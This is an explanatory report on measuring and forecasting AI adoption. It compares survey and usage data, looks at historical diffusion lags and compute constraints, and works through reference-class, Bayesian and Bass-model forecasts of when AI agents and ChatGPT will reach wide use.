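The latest US Census Bureau rate is 21.7% of businesses, for July 2026, according to an analysis of its data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Benaich compares an earlier Census figure with McKinsey's survey and an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The British government's survey adds a fourth estimate:

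| Source | Rate | Date | Who is counted | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 21.7% | July 2026 | Representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| UK government | 32% | January to April 2026 | Representative sample of UK businesses | Use reported in a telephone interview |
| Ramp | 55.9% | September 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for an AI product that month |
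| McKinsey | 89% | May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function |

Much of the difference comes from firm size. Most businesses are small, so small ones dominate any count of businesses. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption at around 37% among businesses with at least 250 employees, about twice the overall rate at the time. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

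The Census figure for large American businesses is still about 50 points below McKinsey's 89%, so size can't explain the whole difference. The Census question covers only two weeks, while McKinsey's respondents decide what counts as "regular" use. Managers who answer a McKinsey survey about AI may also work at companies that are unusually keen on it.

Ramp's measure misses firms whose staff use only free chatbots and counts firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses. Ramp's customers may also differ from other American businesses.

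Small changes in a survey question can affect measured adoption as much as the choice of firms. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. Goldschlag reports that the share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in "any" business function, and the rate was about 18% by the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A forecaster who joined the two series would see adoption nearly double in a few months, mostly because of the new wording. Europe has a similar gap: 20% of EU firms used some AI technology in 2025, but only 4% used it for production, according to Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026).

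### Workers who use AI when their firms don't

Estimates of AI use are higher for workers than for firms, possibly because managers don't always know what their staff are doing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, reported using AI in the winter of 2025–26. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025.

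Even if every employee at the AI-using firms used AI, they would make up only 32% of workers. At least another nine percentage points would have to come from firms that said they weren't using AI. The share from those firms is probably higher than nine points, since some employees at the AI-using firms surely don't use it.

This estimate is rough because the two surveys cover slightly different workforces and the worker survey doesn't limit its basic question to recent use. In spring 2026, about 87% of people who used AI at work had done so in the past week. If that was also true in November, about 36% of workers used it weekly, and the minimum falls to four points. Even so, firm surveys appear to miss a lot of use that employees start on their own.

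### Do firms' expectations give advance notice?

American firms have been fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption six months ahead. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. A year later, the Census working paper reported that 22% expected to be using AI in six months, and the July rate was 21.7%.

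This is a better record than in Britain, where most of the growth came from firms with no plans to adopt AI a year earlier. The shorter horizon may help. The American total could also be right by luck, if firms that unexpectedly adopted AI made up for firms that dropped their plans. Two forecasts aren't many, but the Bureau repeats its survey every two weeks, so the indicator would be easy to keep testing.

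Executives expect much less growth over a longer period. In a survey of firms in seven countries between May and July 2026, a net 4% expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Firms in most of the countries even expected their use of generative AI to fall. If the executives are right, the number of firms using AI in this group is already near its ceiling, and most future growth must come from heavier use. I am cautious about their forecast because it conflicts with the steady growth in every series of actual use described here.

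### How much do people use it?

Nearly 90% of Americans who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it daily, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Since 62% of adults use it, roughly 55% of all adults use it weekly and 15% daily. If mass use means daily use by a fifth of adults, AI hasn't reached it yet.

The share of users who use AI daily hasn't grown either. In August 2024, about 28% of users had used AI every day of the previous week, about the same as the recent figure. The number of daily users has grown because there are more users overall.

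The pattern is similar for working hours. Assuming weekly users work average hours, AI now assists with about 16% of their work time, up slightly from 14.5% in the third quarter of 2024. According to The FRED Blog, the share of all work hours that AI assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period. About three-quarters of that growth came from new users, and the rest from heavier use per user.

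These estimates rely on people's memory of how long they used a chatbot. For late 2024, the journal version of the survey gives a range of 1% to 7% of all work hours, so the trend is more informative than the exact level.

Even in jobs where AI is common, workers use it for only some of their tasks. In the survey behind Equitable Growth's figures, nearly 14,000 workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupations and reported which ones they did with AI. Fewer than 3% of tasks had AI use above 50% among the people who do them, and none had use above 70%. In the occupations with the highest adoption, nearly everybody used AI, but different people used it for different parts of the job.

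Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. The researchers think people learn on one task and then try AI on others. Or the keenest people may have started first. If learning explains most of the difference, hours of use should keep rising for some time after the number of users levels off, because at least one in six of today's adult users started within the past year.

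### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, had about nine times as many seats (paid accounts) as a year earlier. Total messages rose about eightfold, and the average worker sent 30% more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because nine times as many seats and 30% more messages per worker would imply about a twelvefold rise in total messages.

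If messages grew more slowly than seats, messages per seat must have fallen. The three figures would be consistent if the 30% applied only to active users. The number of active users would then have grown about sixfold, and many of the new seats would have been idle. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened, but the possibility is a good reason not to use seats as a measure of use.

Use also varies widely between workers. A worker at the 95th percentile of use sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding. Among people who worked in data analysis, heavy users used ChatGPT's data analysis tool 16 times as much as the median worker.

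The gap in AI use between firms has been widening. According to OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, firms at the 95th percentile generated twice as many tokens per worker as typical firms in April 2025 and 3.5 times as many a year later. Differences in the number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, and OpenAI attributes most of the rest to longer and more complex work.

Tokens are an awkward measure of how much AI contributes, because a coding agent can generate a huge number of them while failing at a task. OpenAI also sells tokens, so it has an interest in presenting heavy use as success. Still, a forecast for the typical firm shouldn't start from the heaviest users' habits.

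### How quickly do existing users take up new features?

Existing users can get a new feature the day it comes out, without buying or installing anything. Most of them try it within about a year, but it can take them much longer to start using it regularly.

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By late 2025, 86% of people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly had tried reasoning, as had 99% of daily users. Among monthly users, 81% had tried data analysis and 88% had tried search.

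Having tried a feature once is weak evidence of regular use. In August 2025, eleven months after the first reasoning model came out, Sam Altman said that only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers had been using reasoning models on a given day before GPT-5. GPT-5 changed the default by switching to reasoning automatically. Within days, this raised the share to 24% among Plus subscribers and from less than 1% to 7% among free users, in both cases a larger gain than eleven months of availability had produced.

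This makes uptake hard to forecast from past behaviour alone. A feature may spread slowly for a year if people have to find it in a menu and change their habits, but use can triple in a week if the company switches it on for everyone. The forecaster would need to know the company's product plans, which are usually secret.

Coding agents have started more slowly in absolute numbers. OpenAI launched Codex as an agent in May 2025, and it had 1.6 million users by March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). ChatGPT then had about 900 million weekly users, more than 500 times as many. Most people don't write software, so Codex may have far fewer potential users than ChatGPT. But even among OpenAI's business customers, use is very uneven, with firms at the 95th percentile sending 16 times as many Codex messages per worker as typical firms.

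Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular job, came out in November 2023. Two years later, they and a similar feature called Projects accounted for about 20% of ChatGPT Enterprise messages. Most of the growth came in 2025, when weekly users rose about nineteenfold. A feature can therefore look like a minor success for a year or more before people start to rely on it.

### Which countries are ahead?

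The ranking of countries depends heavily on how researchers measure use. Stanford HAI reproduces Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, which put the United Arab Emirates first at 64.0% and Singapore second at 60.9%. The United States was 24th at 28.3%, about half the rate Bick and colleagues found for the same months.

Microsoft's researchers build their figures from usage data that the company's own products collect, adjusted for people's access to devices, although Stanford HAI describes the figures as survey-based. The adjustments are difficult, and the figure for a country where many people use AI on phones or rival software could easily be too low.

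The Brookings paper, by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two German-based economists, gives a very different picture. They surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2026:

| Country | Microsoft, working-age people using AI, late 2025 | Worker survey, using AI for their job, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.3% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 36% |
| Italy | 27.8% | 26% |

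The two sources give similar figures for Britain and Italy but very different ones for the United States. Work use should normally be lower than total use, so the American figures can't both be right. I trust the worker survey more for this comparison, because Pew and Verasight also found American use far above 28%.

The economists attribute most of the gap between Europe and the United States to management, especially whether employers encourage workers to use AI and give them access to it. In the original 2024 survey, 83% of American workers whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 7% of the rest. Part of this difference must arise because firms whose staff already use AI have more reason to encourage it.

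Microsoft's figures may be more useful for tracking changes over time, if the method's errors stay fairly constant within each country. AI use in South Korea rose 4.8 points in half a year, from 25.9% to 30.7%, while use in the United States rose 2 points. Richer countries generally have higher use. The number of OpenAI's paying business customers grew at similar rates in most of its large markets in the year to November 2025, ranging from 130% in Japan to 142% in the United States and 187% in Australia.

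### Which industries and occupations are ahead?

Information and finance have the highest rates of AI use in the Census data. OpenAI's number of business customers grew fastest in technology, to 11 times the previous year's level, followed by healthcare at eight times and manufacturing at seven. Healthcare and manufacturing started from a much smaller base, so these growth rates are a poor guide to which industry uses AI most.

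AI use varies widely by occupation. Equitable Growth reports that 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI for their jobs, compared with 8% of receptionists and 5% of animal caretakers. A national average of 45% of workers is far from all three figures, so a forecast for one occupation needs an adoption curve specific to that occupation.

Anthropic's records show that use of its Claude models is also concentrated in computing. According to Stanford HAI, computer and mathematical tasks made up close to 40% of use throughout 2025, while the share for education and library work rose from 9% to about 14%. The share of conversations in which people handed Claude a whole task rose from 41% in January to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November, so a forecast that extended the earlier rise would have been too high.

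Chat logs can't show what share of an occupation uses AI, because they leave out everyone who doesn't. They are also hard to sort by job. The Equitable Growth working paper found that a classifier had put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. Without data on users' occupations, a classifier may be unable to tell a lawyer editing a contract from a scientist rewriting a paper.

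## Do the causes of past delays apply to AI?

Only some of the causes of past delays apply to AI. Chatbots run on phones and computers that people already own, so they avoid most of the old delays over hardware. But companies have to reorganise work around AI, and regulators are still cautious about uses that could hurt people. Agents may also run short of computing power. Forecasters disagree most about how quickly people and institutions can change, and whether AI can help them change faster.

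### Missing components and costly computing

Kevin Drum explained the thirty-year lag by arguing that many inventions had to wait until computers were cheap and powerful enough. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $1.20 in two years.

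Bills can still rise if people use more computing for each piece of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. The monthly spending is still small compared with a developer's salary, but it might not be small compared with wages in lower-paid work.

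The models may also lack a component. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still pays people to pick the best clips from interview transcripts. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he explained that models do a passable job but don't improve with months of feedback as an employee would. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw a good chance of solving this within a year or two, and thought AI could create enormous value even if it weren't solved. If Patel is right, diffusion looks slow partly because models lack this capability, and use could grow quickly once developers supply it.

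### Physical infrastructure

Factories' adoption of electric motors depended on cheap power from outside. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American factories began switching to electricity on a large scale only after 1914–1917, when regional utilities cut their rates substantially in real terms.

For AI, the missing infrastructure is data centres, which Amodei said take a year or two to build. AI companies can't safely order enough for their most optimistic forecast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Amodei said that if the company bought $1 trillion of computing a year for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Because companies are unsure how fast customers will adopt AI, they build fewer data centres,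 which can itself limit adoption.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran one large open-weight model. These chips made up about 40% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests typical of agents. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, partly by assuming that software engineers worldwide who use AI daily would use it as heavily as those at Apple or Meta.

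Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If those rates continue, the number of years until demand overtakes supply is

years = ln(supply / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

Counting from the end of 2025, this gives:

| Type of request | Supply runs short if demand was low | Supply runs short if demand was high |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2030 | Mid-2027 |
| Very long, as for agents | Late 2026 | Already short |

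A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in computing power. Using 4.6 in the formula delays the late-2026 date by only about four months, because demand is still growing more than twice as fast as capacity.

These dates are very rough because Epoch AI doesn't know how large the models behind current demand are, and the calculation leaves out more than half of the world's AI chips. A shortage wouldn't stop diffusion. Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly. The effect would be strongest for agents, whose long requests use the most memory. Memory was already scarce in 2025, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processors themselves, limited the production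 of AI chips.

### Reorganising work around electricity

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a technology that was delayed until people reorganised their work. Factories first used electric motors in about 1884, but steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power for machinery at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). Electricity's share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, about 45 years after factories first used electric motors.

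A steam engine drove a whole factory through heavy shafts and belts. At first, many owners added electric motors to this arrangement, each driving a group of machines. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, put machines in the order the work required, and change one section without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a factory that still worked, so many of these gains came only with the new plants of the 1920s.

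The effect on productivity came late but was large. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital going into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Reorganisation wasn't the only reason for the delay or the surge. Power became cheaper, and hourly wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, as mass immigration from Europe ended. David and Wright attribute the surge to technology and labour markets changing together. The 35 years between the first electric motor in a factory and the point when such motors supplied half of factory power therefore don't measure how long it takes to reorganise work.

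The company that He and colleagues studied had a similar problem with old code. After developers started using AI, their output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference. Companies can rewrite software faster than they can rebuild a factory, but this company still relied on a core first written in 2012.

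### Skills

Many people use AI before they have learned to use it well. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools for their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% felt adequately trained. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI most, while experienced ones got the productivity gains.

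He and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers. But the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Forecasters need to know whether gains come mainly from better models, which can help everyone at once, or from practice, which would take each new user months. At this company, output rose with accumulated use, and AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three major model releases. The comparison with non-users is weak evidence, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and attribute the growing gains from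 coding agents mainly to better models.

### Safety and regulation

In medicine, caution can cause long delays. Amodei pointed out that people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after scientists developed a vaccine, and that even Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. If an AI designs a drug in a day, people still have to test it on patients, manufacture it and get it approved.

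In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. This is good evidence against rapid replacement of radiologists, but poor evidence of slow adoption, since the hospital uses so much AI. Forecasts therefore need separate dates for when hospitals will use AI and when they will need fewer doctors.

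Road safety requirements have delayed driverless cars in much the same way. A chatbot that suggests recipes faces no comparable requirements, so no single regulatory lag applies to all AI.

### Can AI directly replace what people use now?

A product that fits existing habits and equipment should spread faster. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, tested this on 16 technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones. They measured the early phase from the start of sustained commercial production until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. This phase lasted 22 years on average, with a range of 4 to 85, and was no shorter for recent technologies.

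Bento and Wilson classed five technologies as ready substitutes, meaning they could use existing infrastructure and needed little change from users. Their early phase lasted 17 years on average, compared with 31 for the six technologies least like ready substitutes. Size and initial cost did not explain the difference, and the abstract presents ready substitution as the main factor that shortened this phase.

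The evidence is thin, though. The difference is significant only at the 20% level, and the researchers assigned the categories by judgment. Most of the gap also comes from stationary steam engines, which took 85 years. Without them, the average for the slower group falls from 31 years to about 20, only three years more than for ready substitutes. Compact fluorescent bulbs took 20 years to reach 2.5% of sales, even though they fitted existing lamp sockets.

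War may have mattered more. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and a new method of refining oil had early phases of 4 to 13 years. Bento and Wilson link these short phases to the Second World War, when governments paid for rapid development and military buyers cared little about price. They warn against using their method for forecasts, partly because some of its measures can be calculated only after a technology has largely finished spreading.

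Generative AI as a whole passed 2.5% adoption long ago, so the comparison is more useful for agents and robots. An agent that can operate ordinary software through the screen is close to a ready substitute for a person at a keyboard, because a company can use it without rebuilding its systems. Amodei named unreliable computer use as one obstacle to deployment. By February 2026, scores on a standard test of computer use had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

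### The argument that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument for slow diffusion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate three stages that people often treat as one. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, developers build a better language model (invention), a company turns it into a legal research tool (innovation), and many law firms adopt the tool (diffusion).

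AI development and adoption move at different speeds. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a law firm that wants to use it also has to decide who checks the output, who is liable for mistakes and how to bill clients for work that now takes ten minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can change, and that in safety-critical work, the use of AI lags decades behind its capabilities. They therefore expect AI's transformative effects to take decades too. They also think benchmarks mislead forecasters, because the tasks that are easiest to score are often the least like professional work.

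This view doesn't depend on models improving slowly. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two wrote that readers who had accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. According to daily.dev's summary of the guide, they also found little middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, because the two sides disagree about what causes technology to change society.

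### The argument for fast diffusion

In the interview, Patel made the opposing case, calling diffusion an excuse people make when a model can't do a job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, whereas an AI could read a company's files in minutes, share what it learned with other copies, and arrive already vetted. He concluded that if companies still prefer to hire people, the models probably aren't good enough yet. On this view, sufficiently capable AI would spread quickly, so today's slow integration is a poor guide to how fast later systems will spread.

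Amodei disagreed and took a position between the two. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Claude Code takes a developer very little time to set up, yet large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do. Their lawyers and security teams have to approve it, and managers have to justify the cost and plan a rollout to thousands of developers.

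AI can greatly shorten the technical work of integration without shortening organizational delays. Amodei gave the example of an old program that a company has to rewrite before its new system will work. The model can rewrite it, but someone has to notice the problem and ask it to. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also said that rollouts can stall for "human reasons" such as slow purchasing, according to The Decoder.

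Slow companies might also lose their customers to start-ups that organise all their work around AI. This would be like building a new factory instead of rewiring an old one, and it doesn't require the old firms to change. If such start-ups had 1% of a market and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubled each year, they would still take 6.6 years to reach half the market. In banking or medicine, they would also need the same licences as their competitors.

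Amodei's dates are much earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. In a January 2026 essay, reported by Semafor, he wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away. In the February interview, his hunch was one to three years, with trillions of dollars in revenue one or two years after that, or possibly five. Together these estimates give a range of roughly 2028 to 2034. By July, Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei's Anthropic colleague Peter McCrory was saying that disruption to jobs hadn't shown up yet, while Amodei still expected it to come fast.

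### Where the extra code went

Software is the best place to test these arguments, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

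Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap. The 180% includes agents that work on their own, but the researchers couldn't measure those agents' effect on releases. Without them, the comparison is 140% more commits with 30% more releases.

To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a chain of stages, each combining the output of the previous stage with new human work. With the values that best fit their data, this is approximately

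output = (0.75 × previous⁻³ + 0.25 × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

where each quantity is 1 before AI arrives. The exponent means that extra code is a poor substitute for human time. For autocomplete, which only helps people write code, the formula fits quite well:

| Stage | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 55% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
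| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

If AI wrote an unlimited amount of code and people did everything else as before, the formula gives a rise in releases of only 9.5%, which illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about human limits. But coding agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, about twice the formula's figure for them. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later stages. They think the gap between coding and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of those stages. The simplified formula's limit holds only while people do the later stages unaided.

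More releases don't guarantee more use. The number of new apps has risen in several large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Many of these apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

Code review was the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked developers to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level in the tenth month, though the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

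The company mostly dealt with this by letting AI review code. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. This supports the case for fast diffusion, since the company eased a human bottleneck within months. However, reversals are a crude measure of quality, and the company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use. A hospital or a bank might not accept the same solution.

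Science may be heading for a similar bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. AI can check some of these ideas, such as mathematical proofs, almost as quickly as it produces them, but others have to be tested on cells grown in a laboratory dish, and AI can't make the cells grow much faster.

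### What would settle the dispute?

A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what evidence could refute the thesis if both fast and slow diffusion count as normal. It's a fair objection, because a forecast that fits every outcome is useless. Current data cover too few years to tell a five-year delay from a thirty-year one, but these measurements would help:

| What to watch | Would favour slow diffusion | Would favour fast diffusion |
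|---|---|---|
| Releases and use of software | Keep trailing far behind coding activity as agents improve | Catch up within two or three years |
| Gains in old code and established firms | Stay small | Approach those in new code and start-ups |
| Setting up AI in a company | Still takes months of staff time with better models | Agents do most of it in days |
| Late adopters | Keep their customers | Lose them to firms built around AI |
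| Safety-critical work | People still check nearly every decision | Regulators accept automated checks widely |

The first two rows are the easiest to track, because researchers already have the data and could repeat the measurements each year. They would also have to track the price of running agents. If a shortage of computing power makes agents too expensive, use could grow slowly even in companies that are ready for them, and a forecaster might wrongly blame slow institutions.

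## How is a dated forecast built, and how accurate have such forecasts been?

A dated forecast gives the chance that a technology will be in wide use by each of several dates. A forecaster starts with how long comparable technologies took to reach wide use, counting those that never did, then adjusts for the time already passed and any new evidence. The record of such forecasts is mixed. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 predictions made at least ten years ahead and found that about 35% came true close to the predicted date. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI systems improve, but most forecasts of AI use haven't come due yet.

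### Asking a question with a definite answer

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The internet roughly fits that description, but the decade in which it began to fit depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

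One question with a definite answer is when 20% of employed Americans will have an AI agent complete a multi-step office task on a computer, such as checking a batch of invoices, without supervision at least once a week. A representative survey could measure that share.

Agents appear to be far from that level. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 1.6 million users in March 2026. Even if all of them had been American, they would have made up only about 1% of American workers. We can count the lag from the end of 2024, when the best models scored only about 15% on a standard test of computer use, though another forecaster might reasonably choose a different prototype.

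### Starting from a spread of lags

The next step is to choose a reference class. Ideally it would be a list of software prototypes that looked as promising as agents did in 2024, whether or not people ever used them. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list, so every number in this table is assumed:

| Time from prototype to wide use | Prototypes out of 100 (assumed) |
|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 10 |
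| 2 to 4 years | 10 |
| 4 to 6 years | 10 |
| 6 to 10 years | 15 |
| 10 to 20 years | 15 |
| More than 20 years | 10 |
| Never | 30 |

These lags are much shorter than the 20 to 69 years that Gross and colleagues found for energy and consumer products, because agents run on computers that offices already own. An average lag would not be useful here because 30 of the prototypes have no lag to include.

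Two years have now passed without wide use, so agents can't be among the ten fastest prototypes. That leaves 90, of which 20 reach wide use by the end of 2030, so the chance for that date is 20/90, or 22%. In general, if F(t) is the share of all prototypes that reach wide use within t years, and w is the number of years already waited, then

chance by year t = (F(t) − F(w)) / (1 − F(w))

A forecaster who ignored the two-year wait would have estimated 30%. One who also left out the failures would have estimated 30 out of 70, or 43%, almost twice the correct figure.

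A long wait also raises the chance that a technology will never spread. If agents still aren't in wide use at the end of 2034, only 55 of the 100 prototypes remain, and 30 of those never succeed. The chance of permanent failure would then have risen from 30% at the start to about 55%.

### Updating on new evidence

The forecaster can now use indicators to update the odds that wide use is near. An indicator's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if wide use is near, divided by the chance of seeing it if wide use isn't near. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

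One possible indicator is the number of requests that ChatGPT users send to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, which rose 98-fold between January and August 2026. Suppose growth this fast had an 80% chance of appearing if wide use arrives by the end of 2030, and a 40% chance otherwise, because a small group of enthusiasts could also produce it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.4 = 2.

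The odds of wide use by the end of 2030 were 20 to 70. Doubling them gives 40 to 70, which is a probability of 40/110, or 36%. We can update the other dates in the same way, by counting each of the 20 prototypes that succeed by 2030 twice:

| Wide use by the end of | At the start | After two years of waiting | After the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| 2030 | 30% | 22% | 36% |
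| 2034 | 45% | 39% | 50% |
| 2044 | 60% | 56% | 64% |

The last column is the forecast. It gives a 36% chance that agents take longer than 20 years to reach the threshold or never reach it.

The absence of an indicator is also evidence. If tool use had stayed flat, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the chance for 2030 would have fallen to 9%.

A second indicator usually adds less than it seems to. Deloitte (2026) reports that 74% of companies plan to deploy AI agents within two years. But companies make plans for many technologies that disappoint them, and these plans are partly a response to the same products that drove the growth in tool use. Given what we already know about tool use, the survey result might have a 90% chance of appearing if wide use is near and a 75% chance if it isn't (both figures are again assumptions). The ratio is only 1.2, so the chance for 2030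 rises from 36% to 41%.

The 36% is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. It falls to 27% if half of comparable prototypes fail instead of 30%, with the other rows reduced in proportion. It falls to about 28% if the chance of seeing rapid growth in tool use when wide use is not near is 60% instead of 40%. A forecaster should publish these assumptions with the forecast so that others can replace the ones they disagree with.

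### The Bass model

Once a product has users, a forecaster can also fit a curve to the early figures. The best-known curve for new products comes from a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give its equation as

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

Here F is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product. The parameter p measures outside influence, such as advertising, and q measures imitation, whose effect grows as more people adopt. Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, both per year. At launch, the remaining eventual users adopt at a rate of 2% a year. Once half of the eventual users have adopted, imitation adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, raising the rate to 22%.

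New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or 7.1 years with these numbers. If p were half as large, the peak would come after nine years. A product with a small p can therefore look like a failure for a long time before imitation speeds up adoption.

To turn shares into numbers of people, the forecaster needs the ceiling, m, which is the total number of people who will ever adopt. If S people have adopted so far, the number of new users in a year is roughly

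new users = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

The last term is the slowdown as the product runs out of new people to reach, and it is the main clue to the ceiling. With the same p and q, it reduces new users by less than 3% when the product has reached 5% of its ceiling, but by nearly half at 50%. Early on, a promotion or a change in how the company counts users could easily hide the slowdown.

Better statistical methods help only a little. Langrené and colleagues cite research in which a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of parameters and keeps improving the best ones, beat other methods on sales figures from before the peak. Such a search can find the curve that best fits those figures, but it can't estimate a slowdown that has hardly begun. Forecasters can also start with a range of plausible values from similar products and update it as new figures arrive, but the early forecast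 then depends heavily on which products they choose.

### How many people will use ChatGPT?

OpenAI reported 0.8 billion weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Two figures can't determine a logistic curve's ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, but if we assume a ceiling, only one curve passes through both points.

With a ceiling of 2 billion, for example, users went from 40% of the ceiling to 60% in 0.98 years. The ratio of users to remaining potential users therefore rose from 0.67 to 1.5, which gives a growth rate of ln(1.5/0.67)/0.98, or about 0.83 a year. At 90% of the ceiling the ratio is 9, and getting there takes another ln(9/1.5)/0.83, or 2.2 years. Other ceilings fit the two figures equally well:

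| Assumed ceiling | Weekly users in September 2027 | Years from September 2026 to 90% of the ceiling | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.55 billion | 2.2 | Late 2028 |
| 3 billion | 1.66 billion | 4.2 | Late 2030 |
| 5 billion | 1.73 billion | 6.5 | Early 2033 |

The forecasts for next year are fairly close, but the dates for reaching 90% are more than four years apart. Early data are therefore much more useful for predicting the number of users next year than when growth will end.

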